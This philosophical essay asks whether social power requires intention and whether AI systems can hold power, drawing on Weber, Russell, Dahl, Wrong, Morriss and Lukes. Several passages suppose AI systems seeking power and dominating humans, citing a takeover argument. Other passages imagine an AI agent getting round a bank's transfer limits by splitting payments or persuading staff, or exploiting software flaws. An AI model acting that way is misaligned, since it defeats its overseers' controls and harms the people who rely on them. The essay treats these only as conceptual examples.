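# Does power require intention? The intentionalist objection to saying that AI systems have social power

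## Definitions of power that require intention, and the objection they raise against AI

Social power consists in bringing about effects on or through other people, unlike the physical power of an engine or a fire. Parents have it over children, employers over staff, and governments over nearly everyone. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about what it takes to hold such power, including whether someone who changes other people's lives without meaning to has shown any power by doing so. Intentionalism is the view that having or exercising power consists in producing effects one intends. Intentionalists have a straightforward reason to doubt that an AI system could have social power, because it is far from obvious that an AI system intends anything.

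In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) claim that some AI systems already have power. They treat AI as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises. Earlier technologies, in their view, mainly amplified the power of existing actors, as the printing press amplified speech and electricity powered industry, but they describe contemporary AI systems as "power-wielding entities in their own right". They sort power into five kinds. Economic power allocates resources, epistemic power controls data and what counts as fact, narrative power shapes how people interpret the facts, authoritative power rests on accepted legitimacy, and physical power is force or the threat of it. They think AI's power is most obvious today in its epistemic and narrative forms, but that AI could come to dominate any of the five.

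Not every AI system qualifies as an actor. On their test, an entity functions as one when others have to arrange their behaviour around it, have to treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily avoid it. A bank responds to a decision in this sense when it freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it, and so does a hiring manager who sees only the applicants that a screening program let through. Markets shape behaviour profoundly but fail the test, because they have no clear boundary and produce no decisions that anyone could trace back to them.

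The paper calls all this a "functional, not ontological" claim and sets aside consciousness, intentionality and moral status as matters that policy does not need to settle. It points out that lawyers and officials came to treat corporations as actors without supposing that a corporation has a soul. This approach is reasonable for regulation but less safe for deciding what counts as "power". If power requires intention, whether AI systems wield power depends on whether they have intentions, so nobody can answer the first question while setting aside the second. The comparison with corporations is not much help here either, because corporations have directors and employees who intend things on their behalf.

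### One example and four definitions

Suppose a shop manager moves the start of the morning shift from nine o'clock to eight because she wants full shelves when the doors open. Her staff come in at eight, as she intended. She also knows that two of them have small children and will now have to pay for another hour of childcare. She foresees this cost but does not intend it, since her plan would work just as well if a grandmother stepped in to help. A dozen people now walk past the bakery by the bus stop at a quarter to eight, and the baker hires an assistant to handle the new trade. The manager neither intended nor foresaw this. The childcare bill and the baker's new assistant are both side effects, which are results of an action that the agent did not intend, whether or not she foresaw them.

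The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that a person dealing with others could "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever makes this probable. He adds that any quality of a person and any combination of circumstances might put someone in this position. By this definition, the shop manager has power over her staff if she could probably start the shift at eight even if some of them objected. Nobody actually has to object, which is clearer in the newer translation that Anter quotes in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, "even against resistance". Anter also points to Weber's word *Chance*, which is close to "probability" and makes power a matter of degree. The manager may have a great deal of power over a trainee and very little over an assistant who has another job offer.

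The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938) defined power as "the production of intended effects" in *The Forms of Power*, a chapter of his book on power. This definition makes intention explicit and requires neither resistance nor other people. A painter alone in a studio who produces the picture she meant to produce has power in this sense. Russell distinguished power over human beings from power over dead matter and animals, and dealt mainly with the first, but his definition covers both.

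Russell concluded that power is a quantity. Roughly, someone who brings about many of the results she intends has more power than someone who brings about few. He saw that this measure soon fails. If two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich, and one paints good pictures while the other gets rich, there is no way of telling which had more power. The example also shows how much Russell's account depends on aims. It counts only intended effects, so a thing with no aims would have no power by this measure, however much it changed the world.

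The American political scientist Robert Dahl started from a different intuition in his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*. *Studying Power*, on the website Who Rules America, quotes his definition, that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". The test compares what B does with what B would have done if A had not stepped in. The manager's staff, for example, come at eight when they would otherwise have come at nine. Dahl's formula does not mention intention, and on a purely causal reading it also gives the manager power over the baker, who would not otherwise have hired anyone. Dahl probably did not want that result. He held a year later, according to Menge (2017) in *The role of power in social explanation*, that we may ascribe power to a group only if its preferences regularly prevail over the preferences of others. The manager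 has no preference about the baker's staffing, so no preference of hers has prevailed there.

Dahl defined "power over", the ability to get others to comply or to shape their options. Russell defined "power to", the ability to bring about an outcome, whether or not anyone else is involved. People often have both. The manager has the power to open with full shelves because she has power over the people who fill them. Menge, who treats the two notions as compatible, makes the same point about a boss whose power to fire people depends on what others will do when she gives the word. Personnel stops the salary, security keeps the employee out of the building, and colleagues stop working with him. A claim about AI could be of either kind. One might say that a fraud-detection system has the power to block a payment, or that it has power over the customer whose payment it blocks.

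In a 1979 book, the Canadian-born American sociologist Dennis Wrong adapted Russell's definition to social life, defining power as "the capacity of some persons to produce intended and foreseen effects on others". Because power is now a capacity, the manager still has it while she sleeps, whereas Russell's definition, read literally, gives her power only while she is producing something. The phrase "on others" excludes the solitary painter. The word "persons" alone would exclude AI systems, but an argument based on that word would show only that Wrong was not thinking about machines. The intention condition is a more serious obstacle, because Wrong had reasons for it.

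Read literally, the phrase "intended and foreseen" excludes the childcare bill from the manager's power, because she foresaw it but did not intend it. Wrong seems to have meant something broader. *The Social Anatomy and Dynamics of Power*, a popular essay by Barbara and Bruce MacLean-Lerro that draws on Wrong, reports that foreseen effects count as an exercise of power even when the actor did not aim at them, and that only unforeseen effects are excluded. The best reading is probably that an exercise of power must have some intended effect, but also includes its foreseen by-products. On this reading, the manager exercised power over the parents' budgets but not over the baker.

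### Why intentionalists want the condition

In its widest sense, power is the capacity to produce effects, which doesn't require a mind. Rummel lists this sense first in *The Family Of Power* and gives the wind as an example. A reference article from EBSCO mentions the power of a virus to infect a host, then distinguishes human power as the case in which the wielder intends the change. Counting only effects on people would not be enough to make this distinction, since a flu virus keeps thousands of people home from work, and a gale that stops the ferries does the same to a whole island. Nobody thinks that the virus or the gale has social power, and an intentionalist can explain this by pointing out that neither intends its effects.

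A definition of power can easily exclude viruses, however, by saying that only agents have power, where an agent is a system that acts on its representations of the world in pursuit of goals. Menge's definition does this. It makes power an agent's ability to affect what other agents do or are disposed to do, and it doesn't require intention. Agents who affect one another unintentionally are a harder case for such a definition. Zaaiman (2020), in *Power and Influence*, repeats an example from the political theorist Ruth Zimmerling in which two pedestrians approach each other on a pavement and both swerve. Each has changed what the other does. If a capacity to bring about some change in another person is enough for power, as it is in some of the definitions that Zimmerling criticised, then the pedestrians have power over each other.

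Wrong's remedy was to treat influence as the general category and power as one part of it. Zaaiman quotes his statement that power is "identical with intended and effective influence". The other part, which Wrong thought was larger, is unintended influence. Zimmerling developed this idea into a grid. If A means to affect B and B reacts as A wanted, A has exercised power. If B reacts in a way A did not want, or if A affects B without intending to, A has merely influenced B. If A tries to affect B and B does not react, A is impotent.

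A second reason to require intention is that it excludes most effects that come about by luck. The new assistant at the bakery owes his job to the shop manager's decision, but she did not know she was creating the job, so she could hardly have done it on purpose. If this counted as an exercise of her power, so would anything else that happened to follow from what she did.

Requiring intention is not the only way to exclude cases of luck, and it does not exclude all of them. Menge notes that writers on power generally require robustness, meaning that an agent's actions must make a difference to others across a range of circumstances. A boss who can get her employees to work late only when they happen to be in a generous mood does not have power over them, even if she intends them to stay and they do. Menge similarly says that a person who makes a threat lacks power if the victim finds it credible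 only by luck, even if the threat works. The argument from luck therefore supports a requirement of reliability at least as well as it supports a requirement of intention. The pedestrians are a better argument for intentionalism, because people swerve very reliably and a reliability requirement would not exclude that case.

The hardest case for intentionalists comes from Wrong himself, who described a dominating and overprotective mother who unintentionally "feminizes" her son. The example is dated, but the problem remains. A parent's unintended effects on a child can go deeper than anything the parent deliberately tries to bring about, and it seems perverse to count only the smaller, deliberate effects as power. An intentionalist can answer that the unintended effects are influence, and that influence need not be less important than power. MacLean-Lerro add that when effects are unforeseen,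 the actor no longer controls the situation, and that holding someone responsible for every consequence of an act would assume that person was omniscient. Zimmerling also saw an advantage in requiring intention, because if power involves a choice by the person who holds it, critics can criticise that person's choice.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. People are often to blame for harm they did not foresee but should have, so responsibility does not always require intention. The argument also assumes that people talk about power mainly to find someone to hold responsible. A person affected by power may instead want to know who or what is shaping her options, and for that purpose intention may matter little.

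A further difficulty comes from what political scientists call anticipated reactions. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power*, which lists intentionality among the disputed questions about power, describes Carl Friedrich's argument that B may comply with A's preferences because B expects a reward or a punishment, even though A has demanded nothing. In the shop, staff might stop chatting near the till because they guess that the manager dislikes it, though she may never have noticed the chatting. It is hard to deny that her power is at work, even though an intention is hard to find. Intentionalists can fairly reply, using Wrong's word "capacity", that the staff are silent because she is able to get what she intends, even if she did not exercise that ability on this occasion.

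The reply does not carry over easily to machines. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe job applicants who rewrite their résumés to get past automated screening, and video makers and writers who change their style to suit recommendation algorithms. These look like anticipated reactions. But if a screening program intends nothing, it has no capacity to produce intended effects for applicants to anticipate. An intentionalist then has to say that applicants are adapting to the employer behind the program, or that they are adapting to the program as sailors adapt to the weather.

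### The objection and two ways to resist it

The argument against AI power is short.

(1) Power requires intended effects.

(2) AI systems have no intentions.

(3) So AI systems have no power.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than it may sound. Someone who accepts it can still agree that AI systems change what people read, whom employers interview and which claimants an office investigates, and that companies and governments gain power by using AI. Suppose the shop belongs to a chain, and a scheduling program moves the shift to eight because this lowers the wage bill. The staff come in an hour earlier and the parents pay for the extra childcare, just as before. The intentionalist says that the chain has used the program to exercise power over its staff, and that the program itself has exercised none.

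This works well where some person wanted the result, but less well where nobody did. *The Digital Gorilla* discusses an algorithm that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. The algorithm used past spending as a proxy for medical need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less. If no one at the hospitals intended or foresaw this, then by Wrong's standard nobody exercised power in passing these patients over, since the algorithm had no intentions. An intentionalist can reply that the hospitals had the power to allocate care and used it with results they did not expect. That is consistent, but it treats what mattered most to the patients as an accident of the hospitals' exercise of power.

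The first way to resist the objection is to deny premise (1), so it matters how much the classic definitions require. Weber's is the least clear case. Anter finds "intentional and voluntaristic" elements in it, and a will that someone carries out is close to an intention. But Weber defines power as a chance that the holder would probably get its way, and this can be true of someone who is not currently trying to do anything. De Crespigny, who also ties power to producing results in line with one's will, separates particular intentions, which concern specific actions, from general ones. A manager, for example, may want her staff to do as she says without yet having decided what to say. On this reading, Weber requires only that the holder of power be the kind of thing that has a will, not that it intended each effect. That is a weaker condition than Russell's, though an AI system might still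 fail it, and an objector who relied on Weber would have to rewrite premise (2) as a claim about will.

Weber's account of authority raises the same difficulty. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that people give AI systems legitimacy by deferring to their outputs, and they present this as an extension of Weber's idea of legal-rational authority, which rests on rules and offices. But Weber wrote that this sort of control depends on the presence of "one person successfully issuing orders to others". Extending the idea to AI means removing the person who issues the orders, and it is unclear how much of the idea then remains.

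*A Broad Definition of Agential Power* sets a still weaker condition, on which agents have power over an outcome so far as they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The manager meets this condition, whatever she was aiming at, because she can determine whether the parents pay for another hour of childcare by leaving the shift where it was. Other writers go further. Peter Morriss distinguishes affecting something from effecting an outcome, and Steven Lukes rejects the requirement of intention outright.

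A definition of power that weakens or drops the intention condition needs another way to exclude the gale and the pedestrians. The test for actors in *The Digital Gorilla* could do this. Sailors must reckon with a gale, but they do not treat it as making decisions, and a pedestrian is easy to walk around. A draft lottery is a harder case. Young men have to arrange their lives around the draw, they treat its result as a decision, and they cannot easily avoid it. Yet the power belongs entirely to the state that holds the lottery, not to the drum that the numbers are drawn from. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that AI systems have further qualities that a drum lacks, such as built-in assumptions about how to classify and rank people, and that may be enough. But the example shows that being treated as a decision-maker does not by itself give a thing power, and the obvious explanation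 is that the drum has no stake in which number comes up.

The second way to resist the objection is to accept premise (1) and deny premise (2). Some AI systems represent a situation, compare possible actions and choose the one that best serves a goal. One might hold that this is intending, or at least all the intending that power requires, whether or not the system is conscious. A system that works out what another party wants and makes an offer accordingly is a better candidate than the scheduling program, which may only solve an equation about wages. Premise (2) covers AI systems in general, but it may be true of some and false of others.

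The two replies are related, because what should count as an intention depends partly on why power is said to require one. If the purpose is to distinguish steering from mere bumping, as with the pedestrians, power may need only a state that steers a system's behaviour towards a result and corrects it when it drifts. If the purpose is to find someone whose choice we can criticise, power requires much more, perhaps including the ability to understand the criticism. Wrong's definition serves both purposes. This causes no problem for human adults, who normally meet both standards, but an AI system might meet the first but not the second.

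## The robbed almsgiver: Morriss on affecting and effecting

A man stops in the street to give alms and takes out his wallet. A thief sees it and robs him. The thief would have left him alone if he had walked on, so on a literal reading of Dahl's formula, the man got the thief to do something he would not otherwise have done. Yet it would be absurd to say that the man exercised power over the thief. This version of the story comes from *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025), which adapts it from *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) by the political philosopher Peter Morriss. Morriss had himself borrowed the story, and in his version the victim carelessly displays a full wallet rather than giving alms. The alms are a useful addition because they give the victim an aim. He acts intentionally, and his action has a large effect on someone else, but he still exercises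 no power in bringing about the robbery.

Intentionalists can explain this easily, since the man intended to help a beggar and did not intend the robbery. Morriss gives two similar cases, which appear in Fair Start Movement's reading notes, *What is Power?* (2023). In one, a driver overturns his car and his insurance company has to pay. In the other, a financier goes bankrupt and ruins thousands of his investors. The financier affects far more lives than most powerful people do, but his bankruptcy is not an exercise of power. An intentionalist could say the same of an AI system that ruined thousands of people without intending anything.

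Morriss explains the cases differently. To affect something, he says, is to alter it or impinge on it in any way, while to effect something is "to bring about or accomplish it". One can affect a person but not effect one, and one can effect, but not affect, a state of affairs that does not exist yet. He thinks affecting belongs to the concept of influence and effecting to the concept of power. The almsgiver affected the thief, and the thief effected a robbery. Affecting someone is an exercise of power only if the actor "thereby effects something".

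This explanation does not mention intention, but it may depend on it. In a loose sense the almsgiver did bring about the robbery, since it happened because of what he did. If that were enough for effecting, the distinction between affecting and effecting would disappear. The important word must therefore be "accomplish". People accomplish tasks, plans and aims, but nobody says that a landslide accomplished the blocking of a road. Abizadeh explicitly stipulates this stronger sense of "effect", in which to effect an outcome is to accomplish a preference, intention, objective or plan. Morriss's wording also allows a weaker reading. The choice matters for AI because, on the stronger reading, a system with no aims might affect millions of people without effecting anything.

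### Having power and using it

Abizadeh also imagines that the man with the wallet is an undercover police officer who wants a known mugger to attack him. If the mugger does, the officer has exercised power, although his movements may be the same as the almsgiver's. This suggests that the almsgiver had the same power and could have got himself robbed on purpose if he had wanted to. He did not exercise this power, even though he was robbed.

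Morriss thinks of power as a disposition rather than an event. A disposition is a property that consists in what would happen under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely in a cupboard, and someone can likewise have the power to effect an outcome without ever trying to. One of Morriss's examples is the British prime minister's power to dissolve Parliament, which he contrasts with the American president's lack of such a power. A prime minister has this power even if he or she never calls an early election.

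*On the Concept of Power* (Parietti 2015) traces the label "exercise fallacy" to Morriss, among others. The fallacy is to recognise power only where someone visibly exercises it. Russell's "production of intended effects" is an example, and Wrong's word "capacity" corrects it, but the correction also casts doubt on the word "intended". A pharmacist has the power to poison half a town, even though she has never intended to and the idea horrifies her. Her power depends on what she would achieve if she chose to, given her keys and her customers' trust, not on what she intends.

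If "AI systems have no intentions" means only that they do not currently intend anything, it does not show that they lack power, just as the pharmacist's good character does not show that she lacks it. The objector needs the stronger claim that AI systems cannot choose anything, so that it makes no sense to ask what they would achieve if they did. This may well be true of the program that moved the shop's morning shift to eight o'clock, but it is harder to defend for a system that compares several plans and drops any that stop working.

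It also matters whose choice it is. The scheduling program would have kept the shift at nine if its engineers had told it to save parents the cost of childcare, but that power belongs to the engineers, who would be the ones changing the program's aim. For a machine to have power of its own, it must have alternatives open to it as it stands, represent them as options, and take a different one if it assessed them differently. It need not have set its own ultimate aims, because an employee who takes her aims from her employer can still have a good deal of power in carrying them out.

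Morriss's account also differs from Dahl's over outcomes that would have happened anyway. Morriss borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a machine produces rain within six hours when someone presses a button. If power means changing what happens, the machine's owner has no power to make rain on a day when rain is coming regardless. Morriss replies that whether she has this power depends on why we are asking. If she is a gardener, she wants to be sure that her plants get water and does not care whether it comes from the machine or the weather. She can ensure rain on any day, and Morriss thinks that this ability is usually what interests us.

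The same reasoning applies when a fraud-detection system and a human reviewer would each block the same payment. Removing either one would make no difference to the customer, so by a test like Dahl's, neither had power over the payment. On Morriss's account, both could have the power to ensure that it does not go through. An AI system can therefore have power even if people would have reached the same result without it.

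### Passive power

Morriss also distinguishes active power from passive power. Abizadeh, who says he uses the terms in Morriss's sense, describes passive power as the power agents have independently of their intentional actions. His example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen know his objectives so well that he rarely needs to give an order. When they discover that a police officer is building a case against him, they kill the officer without telling the godfather about the threat. The godfather neither intended nor ordered the killing, but it is hard to deny that it happened because of his power.

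The political theorist Brian Barry denied that such cases show power. In Barry (1988), *The Uses of 'Power'*, a review of Morriss's book, he distinguished people who do well by exercising power from "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". He called the second group's good fortune luck, which he defined as the probability of getting what you want without trying. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, illustrate his point with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful.

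The political scientist Keith Dowding went further and called capitalists "systematically lucky", because the structure of society gives them much of what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund think this stretches the concept of luck too far. Politicians' chances of re-election depend heavily on how businesses behave, so capitalists constrain governments by carrying on their normal business. Lukes and Haglund argue that chance is not a plausible explanation when interests and outcomes match year after year.

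One way to separate passive power from luck is to ask what would happen if the beneficiary wanted something else. If the godfather wanted the officer alive, his henchmen would leave the officer alone. If Mexico changed its mind about a treaty, the United States would probably carry on as before. Unlike Mexico, the godfather gets what he wants because he wants it. Abizadeh relies on the same feature when he points out that the henchmen's actions vary with the godfather's preferences. So passive power can exist without an intentional action, but on this account its holder must still have preferences or objectives.

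The job applicants who rewrite their résumés to suit a screening program look a little like the henchmen. If the program began to favour voluntary work over sales experience, many of them would soon list voluntary work. But the program has passive power only if its criteria count as something it wants. Criteria that an employer typed into a form do not count as that. The question is more open for a system that arrived at its criteria through training and uses them to pursue a goal.

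### How far effecting depends on wanting and choosing

On Morriss's account, an agent can have the power to effect an outcome it does not intend, but it does seem to need the capacity to choose. His definition of effecting mentions neither desire nor choice, but both are prominent when he explains what the concept of power is for. We often value power, he says, because it "enables us to do things we want to do". When he discusses blame for omissions, he considers people who could have effected an outcome and chose not to. Morriss's *A response to Pamela Pansardi* calls power an "ability concept", and an article on abilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that only agents have abilities. A glass is disposed to break when struck, but breaking is not one of its abilities.

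This evidence is indirect, because the reasons people value something need not be part of its definition. Morriss could in principle say that a thing with no wants effects outcomes, but he would then have trouble explaining why the almsgiver does not effect the robbery. The natural explanation is that the almsgiver neither chose the robbery nor was trying to achieve it, and this explanation makes no sense for a thing that never chooses or tries to achieve anything.

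Parietti's argument that most definitions of power are circular leads to the same conclusion. Saying that A has power over B if A can get B to do something explains very little, because "can" just means "has the power to". An obvious way to avoid the circle is to define the capacity by saying that the outcome would occur if A chose it. This is informative, but it makes choice part of the definition. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* similarly ties power to what an agent can "voluntarily determine".

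Morriss therefore partly supports those who think that AI systems have power. On his account, an agent can have power without intending each of its effects, and without ever using that power. But he gives them no reason to ascribe power to a system that has nothing like a choice to make. Systems that compare possible actions and take the one that best serves a goal probably do make choices, unless choosing also requires consciousness or free will.

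### Three uses of the concept of power

Morriss thinks people talk about power in three contexts. The practical context concerns what other people can do for us or to us. Hayward and Lukes (2012), in *Nobody to Shoot?*, repeat Barry's remark that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. The moral context concerns blame. People have an excuse for not effecting an outcome if they could not have effected it, but may be guilty of an omission if they could have. The evaluative context concerns how far whole societies enable people to meet their own needs and wants, and how far they leave some people subject to the power of others. Lukes gives special weight to responsibility, and Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, replies that Lukes is not using a concept of power at all.

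The practical use looks like the best argument for ascribing power to AI systems whatever their mental states. Suppose a business owner is about to give an AI agent access to her company's bank account. She wants to know whether it could empty the account, just as she would with a new bookkeeper. The answer depends on passwords, transfer limits and how good the agent is at getting round them, not on whether the agent is conscious.

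As it stands, though, this argument proves too much. The owner also needs to know what a flood could do to her stockroom, but a flood, like a gale or a virus, has no social power.

The owner has to protect herself against the bookkeeper differently than against the flood. She can keep the flood out with a wall higher than the water. But if she blocks a large transfer, a dishonest bookkeeper may split it into smaller ones or persuade a colleague to approve it. So she has to ask what he could accomplish if he set out to take the money, which is a question about effecting. If the AI agent also looks for another route when the first one fails, she has to ask the same question about the agent. She doesn't have to ask it about a simple rule that rejects every payment above a certain amount.

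The practical use therefore gives a reason to ascribe power to some AI systems even if they are not conscious and have no intentions in any demanding sense. Their internal workings are still relevant, because it matters whether a system can pursue a goal by different means as circumstances change. The power is social when those means include other people, as when the agent gets a colleague to approve a payment.

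The moral use offers less support, because we only need to excuse or accuse things that can be to blame, and it is doubtful whether current AI systems can be. The concept is still useful for judging the people around them. In the case of the hospital algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients, we would ask who could have brought about a fairer allocation of care and failed to do so.

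In the evaluative use, an AI system can matter a great deal without having any power. Morriss gives the example of Abel, who is stuck in a locked room. It makes no difference to Abel whether someone locked him in on purpose or by accident, or the wind blew the door shut, because in each case he has lost the power to leave. But the wind has not gained any power over him, and a person who shut the door by accident has not exercised any in doing so. Similarly, a claimant who loses her benefits because of a faulty program is less able to run her own life, which is a good reason to criticise the benefits system whether or not the program has power.

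### Power as resources: Bales, and Dowding's criticism of Morriss

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales follows Joseph Carlsmith in treating power as roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. This definition does not mention choosing. Money is power in this sense, and so is control of technologies such as computing and energy generation. The definition is part of an argument that if some future AI systems select actions because they promote a goal, and if power is useful for almost any goal, then many of these systems may try to get more power. Bales mostly assumes that they will succeed and asks what would follow for humans.

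Bales's argument relies on mental states, though the definition of power he uses does not. He takes seriously the objection that a system can be goal-driven only if it "gives a damn", in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, and that this requires a body and a place in a social world. He answers that future systems might meet this standard, and that a weaker sense of "goal-driven" may be enough to justify the worry about power-seeking. This puts him close to Morriss, since neither requires a system to intend each effect. But Bales would have no reason to expect a system without goals to seek power.

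Bales also treats power over people as something a system could have without using it. He calls illegitimate power over someone "domination", and argues that AI systems with enough control over the economy and the military could plausibly control humans "if they wished to", even if, like the pharmacist, they never did. He distinguishes this from "incapacitation", in which people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, and from "disenfranchisement", in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. These two terms describe what humans lose, as the locked room example describes what Abel loses, so Bales asks separately whether humans would lose these capacities if AI systems gained power.

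Morriss would object to calling money power, because that reduces a power to the resources on which it rests, a mistake he calls the vehicle fallacy. A common illustration is whisky, which can intoxicate people because it contains alcohol, although the power to intoxicate is not the alcohol itself. An AI agent might have a large sum of money but be unable to spend it because its operators have frozen the account. Another agent might have no money and still get a great deal done by persuading people who have some.

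Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that reducing power to resources, the so-called vehicle fallacy, is not a fallacy if one measures resources relative to what other people have. The power a thousand pounds gives someone depends on how money is distributed. In a town where everyone else has ten pounds, it will buy almost anything for sale, and in a town of millionaires, very little. Dowding concludes that strategic considerations, about what others have and how they will act, belong to "the very essence of the concept of power".

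This is a criticism of Morriss's method as well as of one of his conclusions. Morriss tries to work out what power is by analysing it as a disposition, and treats the circumstances of particular agents as a separate matter. Dowding thinks power cannot be analysed separately from those circumstances. One of his examples is voting in American state supreme courts. Studies have found that when judges vote in order of seniority, decisions agree with the first voters more often than when they vote in reverse or random order. Each judge has one vote whatever the order, so counting votes would not reveal the advantage of going first.

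Morriss can reply as he did to Pamela Pansardi, who had stressed how much people depend on one another for their power. He accepted that this was important but called it a "substantive, not conceptual" point, which left his account of power as an ability unaffected. He could likewise agree that how much someone can do with a thousand pounds depends partly on other people's wealth, but deny that their wealth is part of what we mean when we say that she can do it. His account already has a place for such facts, because it distinguishes ability from "ableness", his term for what someone can do in their actual circumstances. A pianist on a desert island without a piano still has the ability to play, but not the ableness.

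The reply seems right about what the word "power" means, but Dowding is right that nobody can tell how much power a particular agent has without looking at everyone else. This applies to AI systems too. A laboratory test might show that a model has the ability to find and exploit flaws in a bank's software. But whether it is able to break into a particular bank also depends on whether it has access to the network, whether the bank has already fixed the flaws, and how quickly the staff would notice the attack.

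## US Steel in Gary, Indiana: Lukes on power without intention

In 1949 the city of East Chicago, Indiana, passed a clean-air ordinance. Its neighbour Gary had equally dirty air and a similar population, but did not pass one until 1962. The political scientist Matthew Crenson compared the two in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which set out to explain why many American cities had never made air pollution a political issue. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it acted, while Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on a single company, US Steel, which had built the city. Greer, in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, describes the company's Gary works as the country's largest integrated steel complex, with a capacity of eight million tons a year, in a city of 175,000 people.

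Lukes's *Power* (2005) reprints a 1974 essay that uses Gary as an extended example, and adds later chapters that revise its argument. On Morriss's account, an agent can have power over outcomes it never intends, but what matters is what it would accomplish if it chose to. Lukes goes further, holding that US Steel actually exercised power over the people of Gary, largely by doing nothing, and that an agent can exercise power without being aware of it.

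### Silence as an exercise of power

Dahl studied power in New Haven in the 1950s by picking out important decisions and seeing whose preferences prevailed. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. A researcher who used this method to study air pollution in Gary would have concluded that US Steel had hardly any power, because the company rarely took part in decisions about pollution and for years there were no such decisions.

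Crenson thought that US Steel's silence helped to explain why Gary went so long without pollution controls. The company was responsible for the city's prosperity, and people anticipated how it would react to controls, so for a long time nobody proposed any. When activists did raise the subject, they could not get the company to take a side. One of them remembered executives who would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, and do nothing. He thought an open fight would have achieved more. The issue finally came up largely because the state and federal governments were threatening to act, and even then US Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it. Crenson concluded that the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" had been enough to keep the issue from emerging.

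Since two cities can differ in many ways, Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power or stayed silent about it. Cities preoccupied with business and industrial development also tended to ignore dirty air. Strong party organisations generally held the issue back, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party machine no favours to hand out. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to flourish, because the party wanted something to trade for industry's influence. Gary had both a strong party and a company with a reputation for power. If this pattern held there, the party was probably not what kept the issue down, which makes the company's part in the delay look larger.

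The interviews do not establish what caused what, because leaders in a steel town may both call the steel company powerful and avoid talking about smoke because everyone is afraid of losing their jobs. Lukes sees the problem. His reading of the case assumes that cleaner air did not have to mean unemployment, and he says that a fuller explanation would need to include other factors. But he thinks Crenson has done enough to answer the political scientist Nelson Polsby. Polsby had argued that nobody can study power by looking at things that do not happen, since there are infinitely many of them and an outside observer will choose the ones he cares about.

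Lukes answers that a claim about power needs some reason to believe that people would otherwise have acted differently, and a mechanism that stopped them. In Gary, it is safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, and East Chicago shows what a similar city did when no single company dominated it. The mechanism was the expectation of how US Steel would react. Lukes adds that a failure to act can count as power only if the agent could have acted and it makes sense to hold the agent responsible for not doing so. One of his examples is the United States' refusal under George W. Bush to ratify the Kyoto protocol on climate change. Doing nothing was a sign of strength because a small country might have had to give in to pressure and sign.

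Intentionalists can accept nearly all of this. An executive who nods sympathetically and does nothing may be doing so deliberately. If US Steel kept quiet so that the issue would go away, it intended the effect of its silence. So Gary is strong evidence that power can be exercised through inaction, but it is weaker evidence that power can be exercised without intention, and Lukes needs a further argument for that claim.

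### What an agent could have found out

In the 1974 essay, Lukes begins his argument with the phrase "exercise of power", which ordinarily suggests an individual who consciously acts to affect other people. He replies that we need not adopt these assumptions in a theory just because our language contains them. He proposes to drop them and say that individuals, groups and institutions can all exercise power, consciously or not. An intentionalist could equally propose to keep them. Lukes promises a positive justification for his usage, and the one he gives depends on responsibility.

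He then distinguishes three ways someone can be unaware of what she is doing. She may not know her real motive, how other people interpret her action, or what its consequences are. A shop manager might give an assistant the worst shifts out of resentment she does not recognise in herself. She might not realise that her staff take her silence in a meeting as a warning, or that the new rota is making someone ill.

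Lukes thinks hidden motives are hard to establish, but no harder in the study of power than anywhere else, and that misread actions raise no particular problem. He thinks unknown consequences do raise a problem, which he addresses by asking whether the agent could have found out about them. Suppose a drug company sells a dangerous drug and its scientists and managers do not know that it is dangerous. If they could have taken steps to find out, the company has exercised a power of life and death over its customers. But cigarette companies did not exercise such a power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. When nobody could have known, Lukes says, talk of an exercise of power "appears to lose all its point".

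This is a weaker condition than Wrong's, which excluded effects that an actor did not foresee. Lukes excludes only effects that the actor could not have foreseen. The difference matters when an actor benefits from not knowing what its actions will do. If power extended only to foreseen effects, the drug company could reduce its power over its customers by cancelling its safety trials. But the company would be just as dangerous to them, and they would depend on its decisions just as much, so it is hard to believe that it would have less power over them.

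Lukes's condition has the odd consequence that a cigarette company could sell the same product to the same smokers for forty years and begin to exercise power over their lives only when medicine had advanced far enough for someone to find out whether the product was deadly. He accepts that applying his test involves historical judgements about what people at a given time were in a position to learn. The result is easier to accept if power involves control, because a company that had no way of learning that its product was deadly could choose whether to sell cigarettes but not whether to kill people. This reason for the condition does not depend on blame.

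### Deference, pollsters and investors

In the 2005 chapter, Lukes responds to Russell's definition of power as the production of intended effects. He agrees that some power is an ability to bring about what one intends, or what one might come to intend. But most actions also have long chains of unintended consequences, and he thinks some of these are obvious instances of power. Powerful people induce deference in others without meaning to. Pollsters can influence an election by accident. A company that raises its prices or decides where to invest opens up opportunities for some people it has never heard of and closes them off for others.

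Some of these examples are stronger than others. Intentionalists can explain deference in the same way as other anticipated reactions. The pollster is an even weaker case. If he publishes his figures and voters react in a way he never considered, he has changed what they do, but only in the way a pedestrian does when he makes another swerve.

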